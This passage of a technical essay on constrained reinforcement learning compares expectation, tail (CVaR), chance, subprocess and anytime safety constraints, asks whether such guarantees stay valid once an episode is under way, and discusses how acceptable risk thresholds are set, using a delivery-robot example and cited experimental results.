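The chance constraint gave a more worrying result with a second algorithm, an actor-critic method, which learns to predict future cost as well as to act. The average cost of the worst 5% of runs rose from 3.33 without a constraint to 4.01 with the chance constraint. The policy still met the constraint, since 95% of its runs had a cost of no more than 2.30.

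### Staying safe for a whole episode

Many safety requirements apply to a whole episode, such as a robot having to stay out of a hazardous area from start to finish. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object that a policy can satisfy a limit on cumulative cost and still be unsafe in every episode. They instead require the agent to remain in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

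They also prove a relationship between this requirement and a limit on expected cost. Let U be the number of unsafe steps in an episode of n steps.

1. If E[U] ≤ δ, then P(U ≥ 1) ≤ δ. This is Markov's inequality with k = 1, so a strict enough cumulative limit guarantees the probabilistic one.
2. If P(U ≥ 1) ≤ δ, then E[U] ≤ δn, because an unsafe episode has at most n unsafe steps. Every policy that meets the probabilistic limit therefore meets this looser cumulative limit.
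3. The best reward under the probabilistic limit must then lie between the best rewards under the strict and loose cumulative limits.
4. The strict limit's Lagrange multiplier caps what an operator can gain by loosening it. With cost measured as the share of unsafe steps, the limit moves from δ/n to δ, so the gain is at most λδ(n − 1)/n.

The difference can be large. If episodes last 100 steps, δ = 5%, and a robot that enters the hazardous area stays there for 20 steps, the probabilistic limit allows this in one episode out of 20. The strict cumulative limit allows an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, or one such episode in 400. The loose limit allows an average of five unsafe steps per episode, so it permits a robot that enters the area in a quarter of its episodes, or one that spends five steps there in every episode.

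As δ approaches zero, the bound on the lost reward shrinks unless the multiplier grows. Chen and colleagues point out that the multiplier depends on δ and is larger when safety is harder to achieve.

They tested the two formulations on a simulated agent that steers around five obstacles to a goal within 20 steps. They trained policies to penalize either the probability of an unsafe episode or the cumulative cost, using a range of penalty weights, and then ran each policy for 500 episodes. Among policies with the same share of safe episodes, those trained on the probability generally collected more reward. This also held with one large obstacle, 100 steps and a cruder policy.

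But the probabilistic version is harder to learn. An episode of 1,000 steps is labeled only as safe or unsafe, which gives little indication of which action was at fault. In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) explain that estimates of how to change the policy are therefore right on average but very noisy, which slows training and sometimes makes it fail. Estimates for cumulative costs are less noisy but biased. As a compromise, they reward runs of N + 1 consecutive safe steps. Setting N to zero gives the cumulative constraint, and making the run as long as the episode gives the probabilistic one. With a suitable threshold, every choice of N guarantees the required probability of a safe episode. On simulated ball and car robots, they report a better trade-off between reward and safety than with either the cumulative or the probabilistic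 constraint.

### Unsafe steps in a row

Two episodes with the same total cost can also differ in how the cost is spread over time. A robot that touches a boundary eight times and backs away each time has as many unsafe steps as one that spends eight steps in a row beyond it. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long excursion is more harmful and less useful for learning where the boundary lies. To compute their measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, then average the largest value from each batch of training episodes. They report EMCC separately for each third of training, using only the worst 10% of batches.

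In one task, an agent must get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that limits expected cost, and WCSAC, which limits a CVaR, both violated the constraint in 11% of training steps. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's worst excursions lasted about half an episode.

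EMCC cannot replace the total cost. The algorithm with the lowest EMCC in that task, 0.19, had learned to take a short path straight through the forbidden circle, and its final cost was 9, against a limit of 5. WCSAC made long excursions during training but ended with a policy whose cost was almost zero.

### Expectation and tail constraints on robots

Eckel and colleagues also compare the two kinds of constraint fairly directly. WCSAC is a variant of the SAC-Lag algorithm that limits the mean cost of the worst episodes, here the worst half, instead of the mean over all episodes. The table gives their results for three standard simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25: moving in a circle, reaching goals among hazards, and hopping under a speed limit.

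| Task | What the algorithm limits | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Mean (SAC-Lag) | 57.5 | 182.4 | 202.3 |
| Circle | Worst half (WCSAC) | 1.3 | 92.7 | 139.6 |
| Goal | Mean (SAC-Lag) | 25.7 | 57.1 | 83.0 |
| Goal | Worst half (WCSAC) | −5.1 | 42.0 | 73.1 |
| Hopper | Mean (SAC-Lag) | 1,217.5 | 264.9 | 311.5 |
| Hopper | Worst half (WCSAC) | 458.0 | 74.6 | 75.7 |

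The tail constraint reduced cost in every task but also removed most of the reward, and every policy in the table still breached the limit. In the circle and hopper tasks, CPO, which constrains only the mean, met the limit and did better than WCSAC on reward and both cost measures. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered more than the choice of risk measure. These figures come from three training runs with only ten test episodes each, which is very little data for judging a tail.

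CPO's results resemble those of policies A and B. In the hopper task, its mean cost was 18.7 and its worst-half mean was 19.2, so nearly every episode had about the same cost. In the goal task, the worst-half mean was 85.2, exactly twice the overall mean of 42.6, so the other half of the episodes must have had zero cost.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) use a broader family of risk measures in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. An optimised certainty equivalent follows the CVaR formula, but the designer can replace max(C − ν, 0)/q with other functions of C − ν. Lee and colleagues apply the measure to single steps instead of episode totals. For any fixed ν, the problem becomes an ordinary constrained one with modified rewards, so the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. Any standard algorithm can train the policy while an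 outer loop adjusts ν and the multipliers.

They tested the method with a simple simulated robot on four navigation tasks, adding random noise to its actions. After 5 to 10 million training steps, the cost was zero in the last ten test episodes of every task. PPO, a standard algorithm without a constraint, had costs between 38 and 207. The constrained robot's reward was much lower than PPO's when it had to press buttons (2.6 against 24.3) and moderately lower when it had to move in a circle (39.2 against 60.2) or reach goals (13.6 against 21.9). Its reward was higher when it had to push an object (2.4 against 0.9).

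These results show that the robot learned to obey a constraint, but they do not show that a tail measure helped. The comparison is with no constraint, and each navigation step is either safe or unsafe. The CVaR of such a cost is the share of unsafe steps divided by q, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it is equivalent to limiting the expected cost at a different threshold. Pooling all the steps also hides how unsafe steps are distributed across episodes, which was the original difficulty. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, A has one unsafe step in each episode, and B has 100 unsafe steps in 1% of episodes. In both cases 1% of all steps are unsafe, so a CVaR over steps is the same, apart from the effect of discounting.

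Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) applied episode-level safety to real robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The humanoid had to keep its body within set height limits, such as at least 0.4 metres while squatting, and the drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres from obstacles. They did all the training in simulation, with more than 500 million steps for each task, then ran the policies on the hardware without further training.

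Their theory covers limits on the probability of any violation in an episode, but training tended to stall when they imposed such a limit directly, possibly because the signal was sparse. They trained on a cumulative cost instead, since the expected number of unsafe steps is an upper bound on the probability of any unsafe step. They also added a small penalty for approaching the boundary.

They recorded the share of episodes with at least one violation over five training runs per method. Their method had far fewer such episodes than PPO without a constraint, and in the walking task it eventually reached a comparable reward. In the squatting task, it was safer than CPO and earned a higher reward. It was also safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO and earned a very similar reward. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well, but only with the right penalty weight, which they could not know in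 advance. On hardware, the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

The measurements are better evidence of safety here than the proof. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, and a ten-second humanoid episode has 500 steps, so a violation at the end counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. With these settings and δ = 10%, Mestres and colleagues' bound on the probability of a violation is about 3, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

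### The case for expectations

The original delivery robot's cost function only counts collisions, so its expected cost is already a probability and a tail measure adds nothing. If the collision probability p is at most 5%, the mean cost of the worst 5% of trips is p/0.05, and limiting that mean to 0.2 is the same as limiting p to 1%. A tail measure adds information only when unsafe episodes can vary in severity.

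Expected costs also add up. Summing them over steps gives the linear programme and the zero duality gap, and summing them over trips gives the expected cost of a fleet. For a large fleet, the difference between A and B nearly disappears. Over 10,000 independent trips, A has a total cost of exactly 10,000 units. B has about 100 crashes and a total cost of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of roughly 1,000. An operator with a repair budget could reasonably treat the two as equal, unless one software fault might make many robots crash on the same day. The difference would still matter to someone standing in the yard.

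A defender of expectations can also argue that the trouble with A and B comes from the cost function. A chance constraint is itself a limit on an expected cost, where the cost is 1 at the end of each episode whose damage has reached k and 0 otherwise. For a fixed ν, the main term of the CVaR formula is also an expectation. An operator who fears crashes more than scrapes can therefore keep the standard framework and use a cost function that counts only damage above some level. This is a good answer if the operator knows what that level should be. However, the cost then depends on the running total of damage, so the state has to include that total, which makes the learning problem larger.

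The most practical argument for limiting only the mean is that a constraint on the worst episodes needs more data. If the constraint depends on the worst 5% of episodes, 1,000 episodes provide 50 useful examples, or ten if it depends on the worst 1%. The formula also divides by q, so with q = 0.05 it multiplies any error in the estimated excess by 20. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sampled runs for their buying problem, and they suggest that future work sample rare, expensive runs more often than they naturally occur. Lee and colleagues need a nearly optimal policy each time they adjust ν or a multiplier, which makes their method slower than one that limits only the mean.

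A mean can also be hard to estimate. Policy B has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a crash, in which case its estimated mean and CVaR would both be zero. Tail measures help when the data include severe episodes that an average dilutes, but they do not help with accidents that have not happened yet.

The amount of reward lost to such a constraint varies a lot. In a second experiment, Chow and colleagues chose advertisements for simulated visitors to a company's website and required a minimum average number of clicks from the worst 5% of visitors. Both of their algorithms met the requirement, but overall average clicks fell by 28% with one and by 56% with the other.

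## Does the guarantee still hold once an episode is under way?

The delivery robot's best policy takes the fast route on one trip in seven and has a collision risk of exactly 1%, measured before the robot picks a route. Once it has picked, the risk for the rest of the trip is 4% on the fast route and 0.5% on the slow one. A standard threshold limits only the expected cost from the start of the episode, so the robot still complies after picking the fast route, even though its remaining risk is four times the original figure.

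Suppose the robot could still turn back at the gate and solved its problem again there, with the same 1% limit. It would choose the slow route, even though nothing unforeseen had happened. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, call a policy time consistent if it solves the problem at the start and also the problems that begin at every later step. The robot's original policy is not time consistent, because it does not solve the problem that begins at the gate.

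### Haviv's example

In decision problems without constraints, Bellman's principle of optimality normally holds, so whatever happens first, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from the state it has reached. Dynamic programming relies on this principle to solve the last decisions first, regardless of how the agent reached them. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy for a constrained problem can violate the principle.

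Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through the example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. A process runs indefinitely, and the expected share of time it spends in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. With probability 1/2, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a earns $10 per step and rarely leads to bad states. Action b earns $20 per step, but the process then spends 10% of its time in bad states.

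Measured from the start, a policy that chooses b has an expected share of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10%, or 15%. That is over the limit, so the agent must choose a. But if the process had started at y, the agent would choose b, which meets the limit and earns twice as much. These policies are deterministic, so banning random policies would not remove the problem.

### A spent budget or a faulty specification?

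One response is to treat the limit as a budget that is already partly used. In Haviv's example, the uncontrollable region uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points, which leaves 2.5 for the half of runs that reach y. Those runs can therefore spend up to 5% of their time from y onward in bad states, and under that limit action a is the right choice. Chong and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the usual optimality conditions remains optimal at every state it reaches if the limit is adjusted in this way.

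Chow and Pavone make the adjustment part of planning. The agent chooses each action together with a threshold for every possible next state, and these thresholds together must satisfy the current one. The robot's threshold of 1% at the depot becomes 4% in the yard or 0.5% on the slow route. The robot takes more risk on some trips than on others to get the operator the most reward for a fixed total risk.

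Haviv objects that a process at y can no longer enter the bad region, so that region should not influence the choice. Chong and colleagues take this objection seriously and add an example in which the adjusted limit becomes absurd. Someone with a lottery ticket wants to be broke at most 30% of the time in expectation. A loser who spends sensibly stays 10 percentage points below the limit. The unused allowance goes to the winner, and it is large because losing is so likely. If the chance of winning is 1 in 11, the winner's adjusted limit is 130% of the time, which rules nothing out. With any smaller chance, the best plan after a win is to squander the money.

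Haviv preferred to require every run to meet the limit, but no policy can do this in the original example, because half of all runs enter the region where 20% of the time is spent in bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest placing limits only on what the agent's decisions can affect. The agent then chooses b from either starting point, but the overall share of time in bad states is 15%, which is too high for an operator who has promised 12.5%.

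Time consistency alone doesn't determine which later risks are acceptable, so the operator still has to decide. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that, under one assumption, any policy that no other policy uniformly beats is time consistent for a suitably constructed series of risk measures.

Limits on the tail can be inconsistent in the opposite direction, as Chow and Pavone show for CVaR. Suppose that trips on quiet days always cost 5, while on busy days one trip in five costs 12.5 and the rest cost nothing. On either kind of day, the worst half of trips costs 5 on average. If both kinds are equally common, the worst half of all trips costs 6.5 on average. A limit of 5 on this average would therefore reject the plan in advance, but accept it once the kind of day was known, whichever kind it was.

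### A rover that drives onto the rocks

The case for calling the standard threshold faulty is stronger when the agent learns of a danger and goes ahead anyway. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover in a cave. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of being rocky, rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels, and the threshold on expected damage is 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. If it reads "rocky", the expected damage from entering is 8, and if it reads "clear", the expected damage is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that enters regardless of the reading has an expected damage of 5 and meets the threshold. In a simplified version of the example, this policy earns a reward of 12, more than any other policy within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

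Solving the standard problem again at each step is a poor remedy. In the simplified version, it stopped the rover from entering after a bad reading, but the average reward fell to 6.12. The rover had set out towards tunnel A on a plan to enter whatever the reading, then abandoned that plan half the time. A policy designed from the start to respect the limit after every reading earned 10.

To find such policies, Ho and colleagues require that, after every history of actions and observations, the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost stays within the threshold. On a larger tunnel task, a standard method broke this stricter rule in 50% of trials and got a reward of 1.61, while their algorithm never broke it and got 1.03. In one rock-sampling rover task, the stricter rule reduced the reward by under 2%, from 11.98 to 11.77. In two others, the reward fell by more than a third, though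 some of that loss may come from the algorithm, which had only 300 seconds to search.

### Subprocess constraints

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply a fresh limit at every step. After each history h that the policy can produce, the expected discounted cost from then on must not exceed a threshold θ(s) for the current state s:

maximise the expected discounted reward from the start

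subject to V_c(h) ≤ θ(s) for every reachable history h that ends in s

Here V_c(h) is the expected discounted cost of the rest of the episode, given h. Low costs early in an episode cannot offset high costs later, and lucky runs cannot offset unlucky ones. Geibel and Wysotzki's grid experiment, which limited the risk from every square, was a simple case of this idea.

With this change, a stationary policy, which looks only at the current state, may no longer be optimal, although one always is in an ordinary CMDP. Gan and Mandal show this with a three-state example. An episode starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability, and both lead to s3, where the agent either does nothing or takes an action that earns 1 and costs 1. The threshold is 0 in s1 and 1 in the other two states. A stationary policy must behave the same way in s3 wherever the episode began. If it ever took the costly action there,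 it would violate the threshold at s1, so it earns nothing. A policy that remembers the starting state can take the action only when the episode began in s2. It earns γ/2, because half of all episodes start in s2 and the reward arrives one step later.

Even finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle, in which each variable must keep the same truth value throughout a formula, into a decision problem. Each variable becomes a state that the agent can reach from many places, and a stationary policy has to treat that state the same way each time.

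Gan and Mandal find policies with memory without listing every history, since the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Their method, value-set iteration, works out for each state which pairs of expected reward and expected cost a feasible policy can achieve from there.

1. Give every state a square of candidate pairs that is large enough to contain everything achievable. If rewards and costs per step lie between −1 and 1, no total can be larger than 1/(1 − γ) in size.
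2. For each state, keep a pair only if its cost is within that state's threshold and the agent can produce it in one step. This means that some choice of action probabilities, followed by pairs from the next states' current sets, gives the right expected totals.
3. Repeat. The sets shrink but never lose an achievable pair, and they converge to exactly the achievable ones. Rounding to a grid makes the process stop after finitely many rounds, in return for small errors in reward and cost.
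4. At the starting state, choose the pair with the highest reward as the target.
5. At each step of the episode, solve a linear programme that splits the target into action probabilities and a new target for each possible next state. Act, see which state follows, and adopt its target.

In the three-state example, the set for s3 is the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The threshold at s1 reduces that state's set to (0, 0) alone, while the set for s2 is the line from (0, 0) to (γ, γ). An agent that started in s1 arrives at s3 with the target (0, 0) and does nothing, while one that started in s2 arrives with the target (1, 1) and takes the action, so the agent only has to remember the two numbers in its target instead of its whole history.

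For a fixed discount factor, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the precision required. But with γ = 0.99 and permitted errors of 0.1 in reward and cost, the grid has about 160 billion points per state. Gan and Mandal's code searches only for the corners of each set, and their illustration has four states and five actions. The method is still far from usable on a robot that learns from camera images, because it needs known transition probabilities and the grid grows exponentially with the number of cost functions.

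### Limits on cost already incurred

An anytime constraint limits the past instead of the future. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total of costs never to exceed a budget B, at any step of any possible run:

P(c_1 + … + c_k ≤ B for every step k) = 1

Their example is a car's fuel tank. Fuel burned is the cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and refuelling is a negative cost.

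The two kinds of limit can permit different actions. Under a subprocess limit on scraped kerbs, a robot that has already scraped 50 has the same allowance for the rest of its trip as one that has scraped none. An anytime budget shrinks with each scrape, but it rules out any action with even a tiny chance of exceeding it.

To stay within an anytime budget, an agent has to track how much of it has been used. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short proof. Two histories lead to the same state, one with enough budget left for a risky action and one without, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot choose correctly after both. McMahan and Zhu add the running total to the state and remove every action that could exceed the budget. This leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose best policy needs no randomness.

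The number of possible totals can still be very large. The problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because it includes the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items under a weight limit). In McMahan and Zhu's tests, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. A version that rounds costs down, and so may slightly exceed the budget, took two seconds for 100 steps. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard.

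McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, later found an efficient way to compute nearly optimal policies under a single anytime budget. The agent tracks how much reward it still has to earn, rather than the cost so far, and looks for the lowest-cost way to earn it. The method also works for a single threshold on expected cost when the operator bans random choices, but not for chance constraints.

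### Harm late in a long episode

Discounting also weakens a threshold, because it gives little weight to late harm. With γ = 0.99, even a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 meets a threshold of 0.01 when the episode begins.

A subprocess constraint rules out this policy because it measures the discount from the current step. By step 42, the crash is 458 steps away and its discounted cost just exceeds 0.01. But the constraint can still allow a steady risk. A collision risk of 1 in 10,000 per step has a discounted total of just under 0.01 from every point in the episode, yet over 500 steps it adds up to a 4.9% chance of a collision.

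Designers sometimes convert an undiscounted limit into a discounted one. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) divides the permitted share of unsafe steps by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99, a limit of 10% becomes 0.1/0.01, or 10. The conversion assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly over time. In a 500-step episode, the original limit allows 50 unsafe steps. The converted limit allows only 10 if they all come at the start of the episode, but 277 if they all come at the end.

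The obvious solution is to leave costs undiscounted. Wachi and colleagues give the cost its own discount factor, which a designer can raise towards 1 without changing the one for rewards. But learning may then suffer. *SaFormer* (2023) reports that all the comparison methods, trained on recorded data, broke their constraints without discounting, and two became extremely unstable. *SaFormer*'s own method, which predicts actions from a sequence of past steps and a cost limit, still performed well.

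### The price for the delivery robot

The table compares the guarantees for the delivery robot, without discounting and with the option of staying in the depot.

| Guarantee | Best policy | Reward per trip | Collision risk per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of at most 1%, judged at the depot | Fast route one time in seven | 6.57 | 1% |
| Risk of at most 1%, judged at the depot and on the road | Always the slow route | 6 | 0.5% |
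| Anytime budget of no collisions | Stay in the depot | 0 | 0% |
| Anytime budget of one collision | Always the fast route | 10 | 4% |

An anytime budget is a poor fit for this robot. Both routes carry some risk, so a budget of zero rules out all deliveries. A collision ends the trip, so no trip can have more than one, and a budget of one therefore rules out nothing. An anytime budget would suit the robot's battery much better.

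The subprocess limit reduces reward by 0.57 per trip. Over 10,000 trips, the operator gives up about 5,700 points of reward and avoids 50 collisions. An operator who cares only about the total number of collisions has no reason to accept this loss if 100 collisions are acceptable. Someone who works in the yard might disagree, since every robot that comes through the gate brings a 4% risk. The operator could also set θ to 4% in the yard and keep it at 1% at the depot. This restores the original policy, but requires the operator to state openly that the yard is allowed to be more dangerous.

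The second row of the table also assumes that the risk on the slow route stays below 1% throughout the trip. If instead nearly all the risk comes from the one trip in 100 on which a pedestrian steps out, when the chance of a collision jumps to 50% whatever the robot does, the average risk is still 0.5%. But a limit of 1% in every state now rules out the slow route too, so the robot has to stay in the depot. To allow any deliveries, the operator must set a limit of at least 50% for states in which someone is already in the robot's path.

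## Where does the acceptable level come from?

The delivery robot's 1% threshold has so far been a given. An algorithm can look for the best policy under a limit of 1% or 0.001%, but somebody has to choose the limit. Designers base it on engineering rules, the record of an existing system, how much reward the robot gives up at each level, or habit. They can also infer it from human behaviour, but that has its own problems.

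### Why the level is rarely zero

A threshold of zero would keep the delivery robot in the depot, since both routes carry some risk. If the robot has to deliver, no policy is feasible.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint "hard" if its threshold equals the lowest cost of any possible run, usually zero, and "soft" if the threshold is higher. In a random environment, a lucky run can have zero cost even though no policy can guarantee one, so a hard constraint may rule out every policy. The form of the cost function can also make a zero threshold impossible to meet. Kent and Chernova write that a developer can specify zero tolerance for collisions with an astronaut, but they used a threshold of 1 for the collision cost. Their cost shrinks exponentially with the robot's distance from the astronaut's workspace and never reaches zero,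 so no policy could have met a threshold of zero.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a positive threshold permits some violations on average, which is wrong for harms such as collisions. They want the agent to pursue reward only while avoiding all violations, wherever that is possible. Where it isn't, the agent should keep violations as low as possible and return to safety if it can. But they note that in random environments even the safest policy may risk a violation from a large share of states. Because this makes a strict division into safe and unsafe states impractical, they instead use the probability of a violation under the safest policy.

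This rule would also keep the delivery robot in the depot, so an operator who wants deliveries has accepted some probability of a collision, even if no one has written it down.

The objection is more persuasive when the robot could easily prevent the harm. Suppose the robot's risk is 0.9%, and it could reduce that to 0.8% by slowing down at a blind corner, at a loss of 0.001 points. Under a threshold of 1%, it has no reason to slow down, because risk below the threshold carries no penalty.

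### Bands of risk in engineering

Safety regulators often handle this problem with two limits. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, divides risk into an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable region, and a region between them. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

According to the consultancy Risktec, hazardous industries generally set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. They consider a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable for both.

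The leading English case on the middle region, Edwards v. The National Coal Board, concerned the roof and sides of a mine road. According to HSE, the Court of Appeal held that the risk must be weighed against the measures needed to eliminate it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that, in practice, a company typically has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They add that critics find this principle vague and blame it for excessive caution and holding back innovation.

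A CMDP threshold corresponds to only one of these limits. If the operator sets it at the top of the tolerable band, an agent that can get more reward by taking more risk will stay there. The ALARP principle allows that only if reducing the risk further would require a sacrifice far out of proportion to the benefit. The Lagrange multiplier measures the sacrifice in lost reward. For the robot, going from 1% to 0.5% loses about 114 points per collision avoided. Whether that is disproportionate depends on how bad a collision is, which is the judgement the operator hoped to avoid by using a threshold. Ray and colleagues' saturation point, below which more safety no longer matters, is closer to the lower limit, where the duty to reduce risk further largely ends.

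Aviation has a much stricter limit for a much worse event. Koessler and colleagues cite a 1988 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, under which the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Borrowing such numbers without their context is risky. HSE says it does not apply exactly the same limits to nuclear and other industrial risks, because hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others. Yet Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have reviewed and copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The resulting limits are fairly similar for the death of one person but not for disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one set of UK rules on transporting dangerous substances treats a probability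 of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit at 1 in a billion a year, 100,000 times stricter.

Some rules also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total harm. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer, whereas a limit on expected deaths would require it to be only ten times rarer.

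### From a fleet's record to a single trip

An operator can also start from the system that the robots will replace. Suppose that human couriers made 1.5 million deliveries a year and had one serious collision a year on average. The matching threshold for the robots is

1 / 1,500,000 ≈ 0.00000067

or about 6.7 serious collisions in 10 million deliveries.

At this scale, the 1% threshold would allow 15,000 collisions a year. Even if every robot took the slow route, there would be 7,500. The fleet could match the couriers only if no more than one collision in 7,500 was serious. The cost function therefore has to distinguish serious collisions from minor ones before anyone can compare the two services.

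Units matter just as much. If a delivery takes half an hour, 6.7 in 10 million per delivery is about 1.3 in a million per hour, or roughly 1,300 times the aviation figure. (A serious collision with a delivery robot is, of course, not the loss of an airliner.)

Risk also accumulates over episodes. If episodes are independent and each has a risk of 1%, the chance of at least one unsafe event in 100 episodes is

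1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

To keep the chance of at least one event in 100 episodes to 1%, the operator would need a threshold of about 0.01% per episode. If the risk is 1% per episode, the expected number of events is one per 100 episodes, even if the episodes are not independent, for example because every robot uses the same faulty map. But the events may then cluster, with long gaps between clusters.

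A baseline estimated from too little data is unreliable. One serious collision in a single year of records is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average of anything from one in 40 years to more than five a year. Checking a threshold as low as 6.7 in 10 million also takes a huge number of trips.

The operator must also decide whether the robots should match the couriers' collision rate per trip or their total number of collisions. If cheap delivery triples the number of trips, the same rate means three serious collisions a year instead of one. Keeping the total at one requires a per-trip threshold one third as high.

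Matching an existing system also carries over its faults. According to Risktec, HSE first chose its limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. A limit chosen this way reflects what people have put up with, perhaps because they had little choice.

### The price of each level

A designer can instead solve the problem for a range of thresholds and see how much reward each one allows. The table shows the results for the delivery robot, which can also stay in the depot.

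| Threshold | Best reward per trip | Reward lost per collision avoided by a slightly stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | none possible |
| 0.25% | 3 | 1,200 |
| 0.5% | 6 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 6.57 | 114 |
| 2% | 7.71 | 114 |
| 4% | 10 | 114 |
| 6% | 10 | 0 |

The figures in the last column never rise as the threshold loosens, because the graph of reward against threshold is concave.

The curve bends sharply at 0.5% because reducing the risk below that level gives up many more points. If the slow route had a risk of 2%, the bend would be at 2%, and that would not be evidence that 2% is acceptable, so the bend is not a reason to choose 0.5% either. The curve helps an operator who knows how many points they would give up to avoid a collision, but that operator could have used a penalty for collisions instead of a threshold.

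Kent and Chernova think thresholds are easier for people to set because a designer only has to say what is good enough, not find the best trade-off. They cite psychological studies in which people who settle for "good enough" decide faster and regret less. This argument is reasonable for a limit on a robot's power use but weaker for a limit on risk to bystanders, who don't benefit from the designer having fewer regrets.

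In research, the acceptable level often comes from the experiment itself. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which researchers first trained an agent without constraints to see what costs were typical, then chose thresholds based on those costs. This makes sense for comparing algorithms, because a threshold that every agent meets would test nothing. But it ties the acceptable level to the behaviour of an agent that wasn't trained to avoid those costs. Thresholds set by convention can be just as arbitrary. Eckel and colleagues' comparison used a limit of 25 for moving in a circle, reaching goals and hopping, although a unit of cost means something different in each task.

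### Event rates as specifications

Roy and colleagues make thresholds easier to choose by restricting the cost functions. Each cost is 1 at a step where a given event happens and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is then

J_c(π) = Z × P(event at a randomly chosen step)

where Z is the sum of the discount weights γ^t over the episode. Dividing the threshold by Z turns it into a rate between 0 and 1. In an undiscounted episode of 200 steps, for example, a threshold of 2 means that the event may happen in 1% of steps. To measure the rate in practice, Roy and colleagues simply average over all the steps in a batch, so late steps count as much as early ones. A score from a learned reward model, which designers often use for language models, has no such natural scale.

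Their application is video games, where a designer wants a computer-controlled character to behave in a certain way. In one task, the character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried penalizing violations, with seven possible penalty weights for each requirement. With two requirements, two of the 49 training runs produced a policy that met both and performed well at the main task. With all three, none of the 343 runs did.

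When Roy and colleagues imposed the requirements one at a time, an agent trained with a Lagrangian method met each of them. When they imposed five at once, the agent met all five but failed to reach the goal. They then added a threshold for success, which required the agent to reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes. With this threshold, the agent met every requirement and completed the task. It learned fastest when the multiplier for the success threshold could also increase the weight on the ordinary reward. The same approach worked with four requirements on a much larger map, although training took up to 50 million steps.

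Event rates make a threshold's meaning clear, but the designer still has to choose between, say, 99% and 99.9%. Event rates also suit lasting conditions, such as standing in lava, better than accidents. If a trip takes 200 steps and a collision ends it, a 1% risk of collision per trip is a rate of roughly 0.005% of steps, which few people would find easier to judge than the 1%.

### Several limits at once

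An operator with several thresholds may also want to know the chance that anything at all goes wrong. Suppose the robot may hit a person on at most 0.1% of trips, a vehicle on 0.4%, and property on 0.5%. For any events A_1 to A_n,

P(at least one of A_1, …, A_n) ≤ P(A_1) + … + P(A_n)

so the chance of any collision is at most 1%. The bound holds however the events are related. If they never happen on the same trip, the chance can be exactly 1%. If they are independent, it is at most 0.997%. If the rarer collisions only happen on trips where the robot also hits property, it is at most 0.5%. An operator who starts with an overall limit of 1% can therefore divide it into separate limits and be sure of staying within it.

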